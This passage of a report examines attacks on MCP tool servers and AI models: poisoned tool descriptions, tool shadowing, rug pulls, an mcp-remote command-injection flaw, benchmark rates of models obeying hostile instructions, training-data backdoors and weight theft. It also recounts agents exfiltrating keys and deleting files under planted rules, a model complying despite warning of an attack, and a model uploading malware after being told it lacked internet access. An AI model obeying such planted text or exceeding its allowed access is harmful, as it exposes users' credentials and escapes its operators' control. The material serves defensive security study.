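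Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes how an attacker could have used the flaw by adding a library with hostile rules and waiting for a developer's assistant to look it up. In Noma's test, the assistant searched the developer's machine for files that hold passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled, and then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup.

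Context7 had about 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million npm downloads, but a poisoned library entry would have reached only the developers who asked about that library. The attacker would have had to make the library look worth using, although Noma says popularity rankings and trust scores can be manipulated. Unlike the Smithery flaw, the attack also depended on the model following the rules. Noma's test shows that a model can follow them, but not how often it would.

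Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on a fix the next day and released it on 23 February. The fix cleans the rules before assistants receive them. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence of real attacks.

Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives it a medium score of 6.4 out of 10. The security company VulnCheck assigned that score, and the database's own analysts have not yet scored the flaw. VulnCheck recorded no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to the systems connected to it. The entry lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected, so anyone who pinned one of those should probably update, even though Upstash has fixed its platform.

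### mcp-remote: when connecting was enough

A remote server normally cannot run commands on its users' machines, but a flaw in mcp-remote, a popular npm package, made this possible. When remote servers first appeared, many hosts could only use local ones. These hosts could start mcp-remote like a local server, and it would relay messages to and from the remote one. Guides from Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face featured mcp-remote.

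JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the flaw, whose public identifier is CVE-2025-6514. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. The program did not check that this was an ordinary web address. On Windows, it opened the address through a command interpreter, so a hostile server could put a command in the address and the user's computer would run it. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. The attack happened while the host was connecting, before the model could call a tool.

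The flaw affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in 0.1.16. The figure in the title of RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* counts downloads, and most users were probably never in danger. The attack worked only if they connected to a hostile or hijacked server, or connected without encryption on a network where the attacker could alter the traffic. JFrog demonstrated the attack and described no victims.

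The flaw was very useful, though, to an attacker who already controlled a remote server. Someone who bought an expired domain would normally receive only what hosts sent to it, but with this flaw they could also have taken over the computer of anyone who still connected through mcp-remote.

Some users may have received the fix late. JFrog's sample configuration starts mcp-remote through npx without naming a version, and npx may reuse a stored copy. The Model Context Protocol security guidance now requires hosts to accept only web addresses for login pages and forbids opening them through a command interpreter. By the time JFrog published, Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop had begun to connect to remote servers directly, so many people no longer need mcp-remote.

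### The dispute over launching local servers

mcp-remote was one program with one bug. In April 2026 OX argued that a flaw in MCP's official software kits affects everything developers build with them. The kits include a function that starts a local server. A program passes it a command, and the function runs the command without checking it. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the function returns an error, but by then the command has already run.

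This causes no trouble when Bob chooses the command for his own computer, but it is dangerous when a stranger can choose it for somebody else's. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that lets users add an MCP server. Any command they entered ran on the machine hosting the tool.

OX then looked for the same mistake elsewhere and ran commands on six live platforms. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, accepted MCP settings from visitors who had not logged in, and OX found 915 copies of it open to the internet. Letta, a platform for AI agents, offered its users only remote servers, but its machines also accepted requests to start local ones. OX altered a request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production servers.

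OX says the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads and "up to 200,000" servers. These numbers are misleading because the function is for programs that start servers. Alice may have built her weather server with the same kit, but it never starts another server, so the function gives an attacker no way into it. The products that OX successfully attacked are better evidence. OX lists ten with serious flaws. When it published, three had patches, the maker of one had issued a warning, and the makers of the other six had only received OX's report.

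Anthropic refused to change the kits. It told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning the change to the host's settings. OX made this statement public, but the only word Anthropic itself put on the record, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, was "expected". Other companies took a similar view. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain replied that application developers must check untrusted input, and Cursor replied that the user has to accept the edit.

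According to the Model Context Protocol security policy, a host and its local server usually run with the same rights, and a malicious server can already run any code because the user has started it. The policy says the kit "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants to confine a server must do it separately. The security company ARMO adds that OX's definition of the flaw would also cover Git, npm and Docker, which run commands from configuration files too, but accepts that the individual products had real bugs.

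Anthropic's argument holds for Bob, who can see the command on his own computer and refuse it, but not for LangFlow, where a visitor supplied the command and the machine's owner had no chance to approve it. It also failed for the code editor Windsurf, a desktop host. OX Security placed hidden instructions on a web page, which led Windsurf's agent to change its own MCP settings. Windsurf ran the new command at once without showing the user the change. OX found that other coding tools, including Cursor and Claude Code, were also vulnerable, but attacks on them required some action by the user. That requirement protects users only if they read what they approve. Delimarsky notes a risk that remains under MCP's own consent rule, which is that users may approve malicious commands despite a warning.

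LangFlow and Windsurf control who can supply a command and whether to ask the user before running it, so the bugs are theirs. But when ten products have much the same bug, the design of the development kit is probably part of the reason. OX argues that most developers are not security engineers and that a safer kit would protect them all at once.

OX proposed two fixes, and the first, a list of permitted commands, looks weaker. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, already had such a list, but OX bypassed it in one step because it allowed npx, which can run other commands. longform.social reports the same weakness in the agent framework Upsonic. Any useful list would have to include package runners like npx, since so many servers depend on them. The second fix is a setting that developers must turn on before the kit will run arbitrary commands. Some would turn it on without thinking, but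 they would at least see a warning while writing the code, and the change would take Anthropic little effort. Anthropic instead updated its security policy to urge caution with local servers.

The setting would probably prevent some of these bugs, so OX has the better case on that point. Anthropic is right that running a command is the function's purpose. Neither of OX's fixes would have stopped the malicious releases of postmark-mcp or dforge-mcp, because the user had chosen the command that started them.

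## What a hostile server can do once it is connected

A hostile MCP server can harm its user through its code or through its text. Hostile code works like any other malware, because the server is a running program and the model plays no part in what it does. Hostile text works through the model, which reads the server's tool metadata and results and may then misuse tools that belong to other servers. A better model can resist hostile text, but the user is still exposed to hostile code.

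Suppose Alice's weather server turns hostile and Bob runs it on his own computer. Its code can steal his saved passwords as soon as his host starts it, as the MIOU servers did. It can also wait until the model calls a tool and then do something extra, as postmark-mcp did when it secretly copied emails. Neither action is visible to Bob's model. If Alice runs the server on her own machine instead, her code can misuse only what Bob's host sends it. To reach his files, she has to get his model to access them.

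A server can put text in front of the model through tool descriptions, parameter descriptions, and the results it returns. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of eleven software frameworks for building AI agents. All eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

Hostile text is only dangerous if the model has tools an attacker could misuse, and it usually does. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers and Skills by Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Half of the servers that could send data out also handled untrusted content and had access to sensitive data. Someone like Bob, who connects separate servers for files and email, creates the same combination.

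### Tool poisoning and tool shadowing

In tool poisoning, a hostile server hides instructions in a tool's metadata. The user doesn't normally see them, but the model reads them and may treat them as part of its task. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack on 6 April 2025, according to *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Tool shadowing is a form of poisoning in which one server's tool description changes how the model uses another server's tool. For a harmless example, suppose Bob has connected Alice's weather server and a calendar server from a different company. Alice's tool description covers the forecast that the tool returns, but it also includes an instruction to end the title of every calendar entry with "bring an umbrella".

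Bob asks his assistant to book a dentist's appointment for Tuesday. His host sends the model the request and the tools from both servers, including Alice's extra sentence. The model picks the calendar tool and writes the title "Dentist, bring an umbrella". The calendar server saves the entry as written. The model never called the weather tool, and Alice's server did nothing during the exchange except stay connected. An attacker could use the same steps to change the recipient of an email.

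Approval prompts give Bob some protection, but the prompt he sees is for the calendar tool, which he trusts and expected to use. He can catch the change only by reading the values in the call. Some actions may not produce a prompt. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that agents could often read and change files without confirmation but usually needed it to run code, so attacks through files were more likely to succeed.

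Some hostile text asks for personal information without giving the model any instructions. Zhao and colleagues describe a restaurant-booking tool that asks for the user's health details, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. The model supplies them, and the server's owner gets medical information that the booking didn't need. MCP also lets a server ask the user questions directly, so a hostile one could offer a prize and ask for an identity number.

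### Twelve attacks on three hosts

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues published a test of twelve types of attack by hostile servers. Three use the server's name and description, its start-up settings, or the code that runs when it starts. The other nine use the description, code or output of the three things a server can offer, which are tools, resources (data for the model to read) and prompts (ready-made requests that a user can select).

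The researchers built one hostile server for each type and connected it to Claude Desktop, Cursor and a host made with the open-source framework fast-agent. They tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not every model ran on every host, so there were ten host-model pairs. They ran each attack 15 times per pair, each time in a new conversation, and counted a success when the server achieved its aim without the host or the model stopping it. They left Cursor out of the attacks that used resources and prompts, so those ran on six pairs.

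| What the attacker uses | Lowest and highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Start-up settings | 100% for every pair |
| Start-up code | 100% for every pair |
| Code of a tool | 100% for every pair |
| Code of a resource | 100% for every pair |
| Code of a prompt | 100% for every pair |
| Output of a tool | 100% for every pair |
| Server name and description | 67% to 100% |
| Tool metadata | 0% to 100% |
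| Resource metadata | 13% to 100% (by model, in a separate test) |
| Output of a resource | 0% to 100% |
| Output of a prompt | 0% to 100% |
| Prompt metadata | no rate, because it targets the user |

Six types of attack worked every time. Five did not depend on the model's judgement, because the hosts accepted the settings and ran the code without checking either. The sixth, hostile tool output, passed through the model. Zhao and colleagues attribute its success to hosts that don't filter what tools return, but every model also relayed the content to the user when it could have withheld it.

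The success rates of the other text attacks varied with both the host and the model. Poisoned tool metadata worked on GPT-4o every time in fast-agent and never in Cursor. The researchers suspected that the difference came from Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives its model. When they put that prompt into fast-agent, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. But the prompt helped only GPT-4o, and the same attack worked at least 93% of the time on the other three models tested in Cursor.

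The way a host packages text also affected how often attacks worked. Claude Desktop passes a resource to the model as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it into the user's message. With Claude Sonnet 4, instructions hidden in a resource worked in every trial on Claude Desktop and in 13.3% of trials on fast-agent. A developer could therefore make a host less safe through a formatting choice that seems unrelated to security.

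The test used only one server for each type, so each rate measures how reliably one particular design worked. A more skilful attacker might do better with the types that sometimes failed, and a clumsy one might do worse. Newer models have also replaced all five models tested, which matters for the text attacks but hardly at all for the code attacks.

### What two scanners caught

Zhao and colleagues also generated 120 hostile servers, ten of each type, and ran two popular free scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, checks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions and in the way data could move between tools. It flagged 4 of the 120 servers, and all 4 had poisoned descriptions.

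Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read a server's settings and source code. Using GPT-4o, it detected all 30 servers that hid hostile code in their start-up routine, a resource or a prompt. It was much weaker at detecting hostile text, finding 4 of the 10 poisoned tool descriptions and 2 of the 10 hostile tool outputs.

mcp-scan has to start a server in order to read its descriptions, so any hostile start-up code runs before the scan is finished. Anyone who uses it to check an unknown local server on their own computer could infect the computer by doing so. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server, and its results could differ between runs. At that price, scanning the 14,353 servers in Kraishan's census would cost about $7,200:

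14,353 × $0.50 = $7,176.50

This is too slow for a user who wants to install a server now, but practical for a company that runs a registry. All 120 servers in the test were hostile, so it didn't measure how often the scanner flags harmless ones. If it flags many, the registry's staff would have a long list to check by hand.

### How newer models respond to hostile instructions

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested tool poisoning on 18 models in July 2026. Each test connected an agent to an ordinary server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a hostile server whose text was written to make the agent send out a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. They ran 45 versions of the attack on every model, through eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests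 that gave a clear result, or 22.9%.

A test counted as a success when the agent made a call that the attacker wanted or contacted the attacker's address. The planted secret verifiably arrived in only 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total. That figure is probably too low as a measure of theft, because in 1,067 of the successful tests the model called a tool on the hostile server itself, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put into it.

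The attacks' success rate varied widely by model: 0.4% against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5, 44.0% against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. In four tests, Claude Sonnet 5 told the user that the text was an attack but still made the call the attacker wanted, so a warning from a model doesn't mean it has refused.

The frameworks made much less difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the calls that the model wrote. These results don't contradict the effect of Cursor's system prompt in the 2025 test, because Shaikh and Montaruli gave every set-up the same system prompt. A host's developer can still make a model more careful through the system prompt.

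Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded framework in the study, said its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft and the maker of the framework Haystack replied that users are supposed to connect only servers they trust. This does not protect someone who has been tricked into trusting a server, so in practice the model is the defence against hostile descriptions.

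*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, tried 1,348 malicious cases on 20 agent set-ups and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The July results don't support a general rule either way. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, but attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%). Each company's training choices probably matter more than a model's size or age. Shaikh and Montaruli also warn that they drew their attacks from published techniques, so some models may have scored well because their training included similar examples.

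*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. With no added defence, one of 43 attacks that hid instructions in material the model had to read succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 12%, which is still far below the near-certain success of 2025.

### False results and tools that only look useful

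Newer models are much worse at noticing a server that lies. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) simulated servers that answered honestly for several calls and then turned hostile. It tested six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer used the server's false information without flagging it. The average success rate was 69.5%, and the lowest was 60.2%, against GPT-5.

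The average combines very different success rates for deceiving the model and giving it orders. An attack in which the server returned genuine data about a different company or place from the one requested fooled Claude Opus 4.8 in 91.4% of tests. When a server tried in a single step to get secrets from outside its own area, such as private keys, the same model complied 8.6% of the time. However, a slower attack that collected secrets a little at a time over many calls succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 54.8% of tests, though it never worked on GPT-5.

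A model can recognise that the user would not want it to hand over private keys, but it cannot detect a false stock price without another source to compare it with, so it passes the error on to the user. Some of the high success rates therefore have little to do with the quality of the model. In one attack the server stopped returning data, and this counted as a success in 94% to 100% of the tests.

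Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that correct answers to the first calls made the models more likely to accept the false ones that followed. Their results don't establish this, because they report no comparison with servers that gave false answers from the first call, and they leave a systematic test of the timing to later work. Whether or not they influence the model, the early answers help an attacker because a person who tries the server briefly before adopting it will see only correct answers.

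A hostile tool may also succeed just by being available. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to AI agents. Two attacks that needed only the presence of a malicious tool worked on average 94% and 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost the same as against older models. Attacks that depended on the wording of a tool's description had average success rates between 0% and 59% on the three newer models. An agent will generally call a tool that fits its task, and it would be useless if it refused to.

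It is therefore much harder to steal files by sending hostile instructions to the best 2026 models, at least with the kinds of attack that researchers have published. Users of weaker models remain exposed. A hostile server can still mislead, and can still collect whatever the model sends it in ordinary use, almost as easily as before.

### Hostile text in published servers

In November 2026 OX Security published a study of 542,207 software components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and Skills, which it had analysed between July and October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX had flagged contained prompt injection (text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions) or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when a user installed the package or a program loaded it.

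This seems to conflict with Kraishan's census, which found no obvious tool poisoning in 14,353 servers. But OX's 22% is a share of the servers it had already flagged as suspicious, while Kraishan divided by all the servers scanned. The number that OX flagged is missing from Infosecurity Magazine's report. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that OX examined 20,000 MCP servers and flagged 50 of them. Then 11 would contain hostile text:

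50 × 22% = 11 servers

11 ÷ 20,000 = 0.055% of all servers

That would be below the upper limit of about 0.09% that the Kraishan data gives when counting only repositories with readable tool definitions. Both results could be right if bad servers are rare but often contain hostile text.

The two studies also searched in different places and probably for different things. Kraishan looked for plainly worded instructions in source code on GitHub. OX says that 67% of the MCP servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where outsiders can't verify the code. Searches for fixed patterns also miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner of this kind that caught only 20 of their own 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. OX may use broader methods that catch more text, both hostile and harmless, but Infosecurity Magazine's account includes no error rate.

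The 22% and 16% don't show that attackers now prefer text to code, because the 16% leaves out code that runs later, when the host starts the server or the model calls a tool. The line in postmark-mcp that copied emails ran only when somebody sent one, so it would not have counted in either group. At least 62% of the flagged servers were in neither group and had some other problem.

OX reports that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. This suggests that rug pulls are less common than servers that are hostile from the start, although OX's observations cover only four months and some servers could have turned hostile before then. Comparing a new version with an old one would not help users of a server whose first version was already hostile.

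### Attacks that used hostile text

Criminals have tried hostile text as well. SANDWORM_MODE, the npm malware that Socket found in February 2026, added its own MCP server to victims' coding tools. Raj (2026) analysed it for the security company Endor Labs in *SANDWORM_MODE*. It was ordinary malware in most respects. Once a developer had installed one of the misspelt packages, it collected npm and GitHub tokens, passwords from the computer's settings and cryptocurrency wallets, and searched any password manager that was open.

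The part of the malware that dealt with AI tools saved a small MCP server in a folder whose name a developer would take for harmless utilities. It added this server to a coding tool's settings and left the user's existing servers in place, so nothing appeared to be wrong.

The hidden instructions in the server's tool descriptions told the model that it had to collect private keys and cloud credentials for the tools to work, and that it should not mention this to the user. A model that obeyed would read the files with its own tools and send their contents to the server in an ordinary tool call.

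Raj found that the server saved the stolen credentials in a file on the victim's own computer and had no code for sending them anywhere. No other part of the malware read the file. Raj suggests that the feature was unfinished, that a later infection was supposed to collect the file, or that the attackers planned to add the missing code in an update.

This makes SANDWORM_MODE weak evidence that text attacks work in practice. The malware stole keys itself, and the server was a backup that would have worked only if the model followed the instructions and someone later retrieved the file. Raj doesn't report whether any model followed them.

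*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes an August 2026 campaign in which attackers spread an MCP server called productivity-suite by proposing changes to public GitHub projects. The server offered to format and summarise text. After the host had called its tools three times, the server replaced the text it gave the model with instructions to look for private keys, cloud credentials, the user's command history and settings for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

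This is a rug pull that happens within minutes and needs no new release. The server's published name and version stay the same, so pinning the version would not prevent it. A scanner that connected to productivity-suite and read its tool descriptions once, before calling any tool, would have seen only the harmless ones.

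## Why a tool server can be cheaper to attack than the model

An attacker who wants Bob's private keys can publish a hostile tool server and wait for him to install it, or can attack the AI model he uses. Attacking the model can mean stealing its weights (the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run it), corrupting its training, manipulating it through the text it reads, or breaking into the company that runs it. These attacks on the model cost anywhere from almost nothing to many millions of dollars. Attacking through a tool server costs far less than stealing a model's weights, but not always less than manipulating the model through its input.

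| Attack | Access needed | Cost or difficulty on record | Chance of being caught | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a fake MCP server | An npm or GitHub account | Free registration, plus days to months of preparation | Researchers found known cases after days or months, often without naming the author | Files and credentials of people who install it |
| Stealing the weights | The machines that hold them | Probably over $1 million against a well-secured company | Copying terabytes is conspicuous, but state hackers often go unnoticed for years | Unrestricted use of the model |
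| Corrupting the training | Web pages that the developer collects | 250 documents, in tests on small models | Low at first, though the developer can search the data and the model later | A hidden behaviour in one model |
| Manipulating the input | Any text the model will read | Almost free per attempt | Low, unless the model or the user notices | Whatever the model can do for that user |
| Breaking into the company | A weak supplier, login or employee | Under 12 hours for AI agents in one case, after days of failed attempts | High in that case | Business data in that case |

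### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about the theft of model weights, 14 of them from leading AI companies. It listed 38 methods, including bribery, attacks on outdated software and an armed break-in. It also sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same classes. The lowest is one person with some expertise, a few days and $1,000. The middle one is ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and also includes insiders. The highest is about 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion, which only a handful of states could organise.

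Each class of attacker has a matching level of security that should stop it. A company at Security Level 3 would probably stop the ten professionals, so an attacker would usually need more than $1 million to steal its weights. That figure is inferred from budgets and is not a price. RAND warns that price estimates are especially misleading for states. A way of breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

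The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND expects to make copying them easier to notice or block. Suppose a thief limits the transfer to one megabyte per second to avoid attention. Each terabyte then takes:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A hostile MCP server that steals Bob's private key needs to send only a few kilobytes. A slow theft might still succeed, because, according to RAND, most of the advanced groups that work for states stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

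A model's weights are valuable to steal. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture and the hardware to run it, but can then use the model without anyone monitoring or restricting them. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

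Later work has concentrated on defending against states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility meant to meet Security Level 5, the highest level. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach the same level, which suggests it doesn't think the industry has reached it yet.

An attacker may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs. RAND included this among its 38 methods, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions Anthropic's concern about illicit distillation of Claude. A customer can collect the outputs through ordinary access, without a break-in, but distillation gives the attacker only an imitation of the model and nothing that belongs to its users.

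### Corrupting the training

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to influence a model by publishing documents there. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents matters more than their share.

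They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents the backdoor worked in models of every size, and with 100 it did not. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

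250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

Writing 250 documents takes about as little work as copying an MCP server. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, but Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

The result is less useful to a criminal than it first appears. The backdoors only made the model do simple things, such as write gibberish or switch from English to German, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training that developers do later. Their largest model was also small by current standards. It had 13 billion parameters, which take up about 26 gigabytes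 at two bytes each, while leading models take up terabytes.

To steal Bob's keys this way, an attacker would have to plant a much more complex behaviour, wait for a developer to train and release the model, and then get the trigger into one of Bob's conversations. An attacker who can put text into Bob's conversation would probably try ordinary hostile instructions first. The poisoned documents could be anonymous, but the attacker has to finalise them before training starts, and the developer can search both the data and the finished model afterwards. An attacker who publishes a hostile server can see within days whether it works.

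### Manipulating the model through what it reads

Prompt injection is the easiest way to attack a model. The attacker only needs to put text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and does not have to steal anything or persuade anyone to install software.

Repeated attempts help the attacker, though less than one might expect. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, with what it called very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed almost every time:

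1 − 0.953^100 = 99.2%

The true figure was much lower, so some attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers tried them. Models from Google and OpenAI did worse, with attack success rates of up to 92%.

An attack's chance of success depends on the model's surroundings as well as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted setting. When it was operating a computer through the screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

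In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted most injections typed directly into the chat but did worse against those that arrived through tools and outside content, as injections from an MCP server would.

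An attacker can spread attempts over many people instead of repeating them on one. A hostile web page that succeeds against 1% of the agents that read it could still be worth writing if enough agents visit. Each success lets the attacker do whatever the model can do in that session, which might include reading files and sending email. A hostile MCP server gives the attacker longer-lasting access, because the host starts it again at every launch.

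### Breaking into the company

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in its suppliers' business software. Cathedral makes cybersecurity tools for the US government, and was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to break in and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, job offers, salary information and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of these messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's account.

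Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and that the data there included contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services disconnected until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

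The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI startup Cognition, called the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

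The 12 hours don't include the days of failed attempts, and Cathedral is a professional company that has raised $160 million from investors. Even so, the suppliers' software was clearly an easier way in than Anthropic's own. The intrusion doesn't show how much harder it would have been to get from the sales and personnel systems to the weights. It also didn't involve MCP, but it exploited the same kind of trust, because Anthropic depended on code that other companies had written.

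Spying on a company in person does not require a weak supplier but carries a greater personal risk. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* mentions an arrest in the same month over the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room used by one of the company's leaders. An employee who steals data also risks being caught, because the company knows their name and can trace what they opened, whereas npm may have only an email address for a package's author.

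Some of an AI company's secrets are easier to steal than its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques a company uses to build better models. These are spread across laptops, documents and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. The experts they consulted thought that even a lone amateur with $1,000 could plausibly obtain them through exposed passwords, deception, former employees or compromised software packages. RAND's method assumes the target has the security of an average technology company, so the ratings probably understate the difficulty of attacking a leading laboratory.

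### What a fake server might earn

The return on a hostile server depends on how many people install it and how much the attacker can make from each of them:

expected return = (installs × share that yield something × value per victim) − cost of publishing − expected cost of being caught

The numbers in this example are invented because no published study has measured all of these quantities. Suppose 100 people install a fake server, and 10% of them each have something worth $500 that the attacker can spend or sell. The attacker's time costs $2,000. The attacker also faces a 1% chance of a punishment they would pay $100,000 to avoid, which adds an expected cost of $1,000.

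100 × 10% × $500 = $5,000

$5,000 − $2,000 − $1,000 = $2,000 profit

Changing only the number of installs gives very different results:

| Installs | Income | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $750 | −$2,250 |
| 60 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $47,000 |

The attacker breaks even at 60 installs, which many fake servers may never reach. GovTech reports an accident that gives a rough idea of how many downloads an unknown package attracts. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but it uploaded malware it had written for the test to a public download platform. Fifteen systems downloaded it in about an hour, and at least one belonged to a security company that routinely analyses such files. The 1,643 downloads of postmark-mcp may also have included hardly any users.

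The assumed income of $5,000 may also be too high. MIOU's known takings of $49,900 average about $1,400 for each of its 36 live repositories. Its operators could accept a low income per repository because they automated most of the work.

Other ways into the supply chain change other parts of the formula. An attacker who takes over a genuine server gets its existing users, but first has to steal a login and may have little time (35 minutes in the GHAPPIER case). A poisoned dependency can reach far more people than any single server, but it takes more work. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers had to compromise another project first.

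Stealing weights has a different structure, because there is one target and the attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose an operation costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success. If the weights are worth $78 million to the thief, the reported cost of training GPT-4, the thief loses money on average:

1% × $78 million − $1 million = −$220,000

With a 2% chance of success, the same operation has an expected profit of $560,000, far more than the fake server in the example. Weight theft may therefore have the higher expected return for an attacker who can afford it. But $1 million would also pay for 500 fake servers at $2,000 each, and an attacker with only $2,000 can't attempt the theft. The fake server is cheaper in that it requires a small stake and the attacker quickly learns whether it will pay.

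AI is likely to reduce that stake further. Zhao and colleagues concluded that attackers could produce hostile servers in large numbers "at virtually no cost". Models are also learning to do the parts of the work beyond writing code. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says that OpenAI's model attempted simulated attacks on maintainers in independent evaluations and created fake identities. If AI cut the cost of publishing from $2,000 to $200 in the example above, the attacker would break even at 24 installs instead of 60. AI should also make it cheaper to break into companies, as Cathedral's agents did, so it is hard to predict whether the gap between the two costs will widen.

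### Why the costs differ

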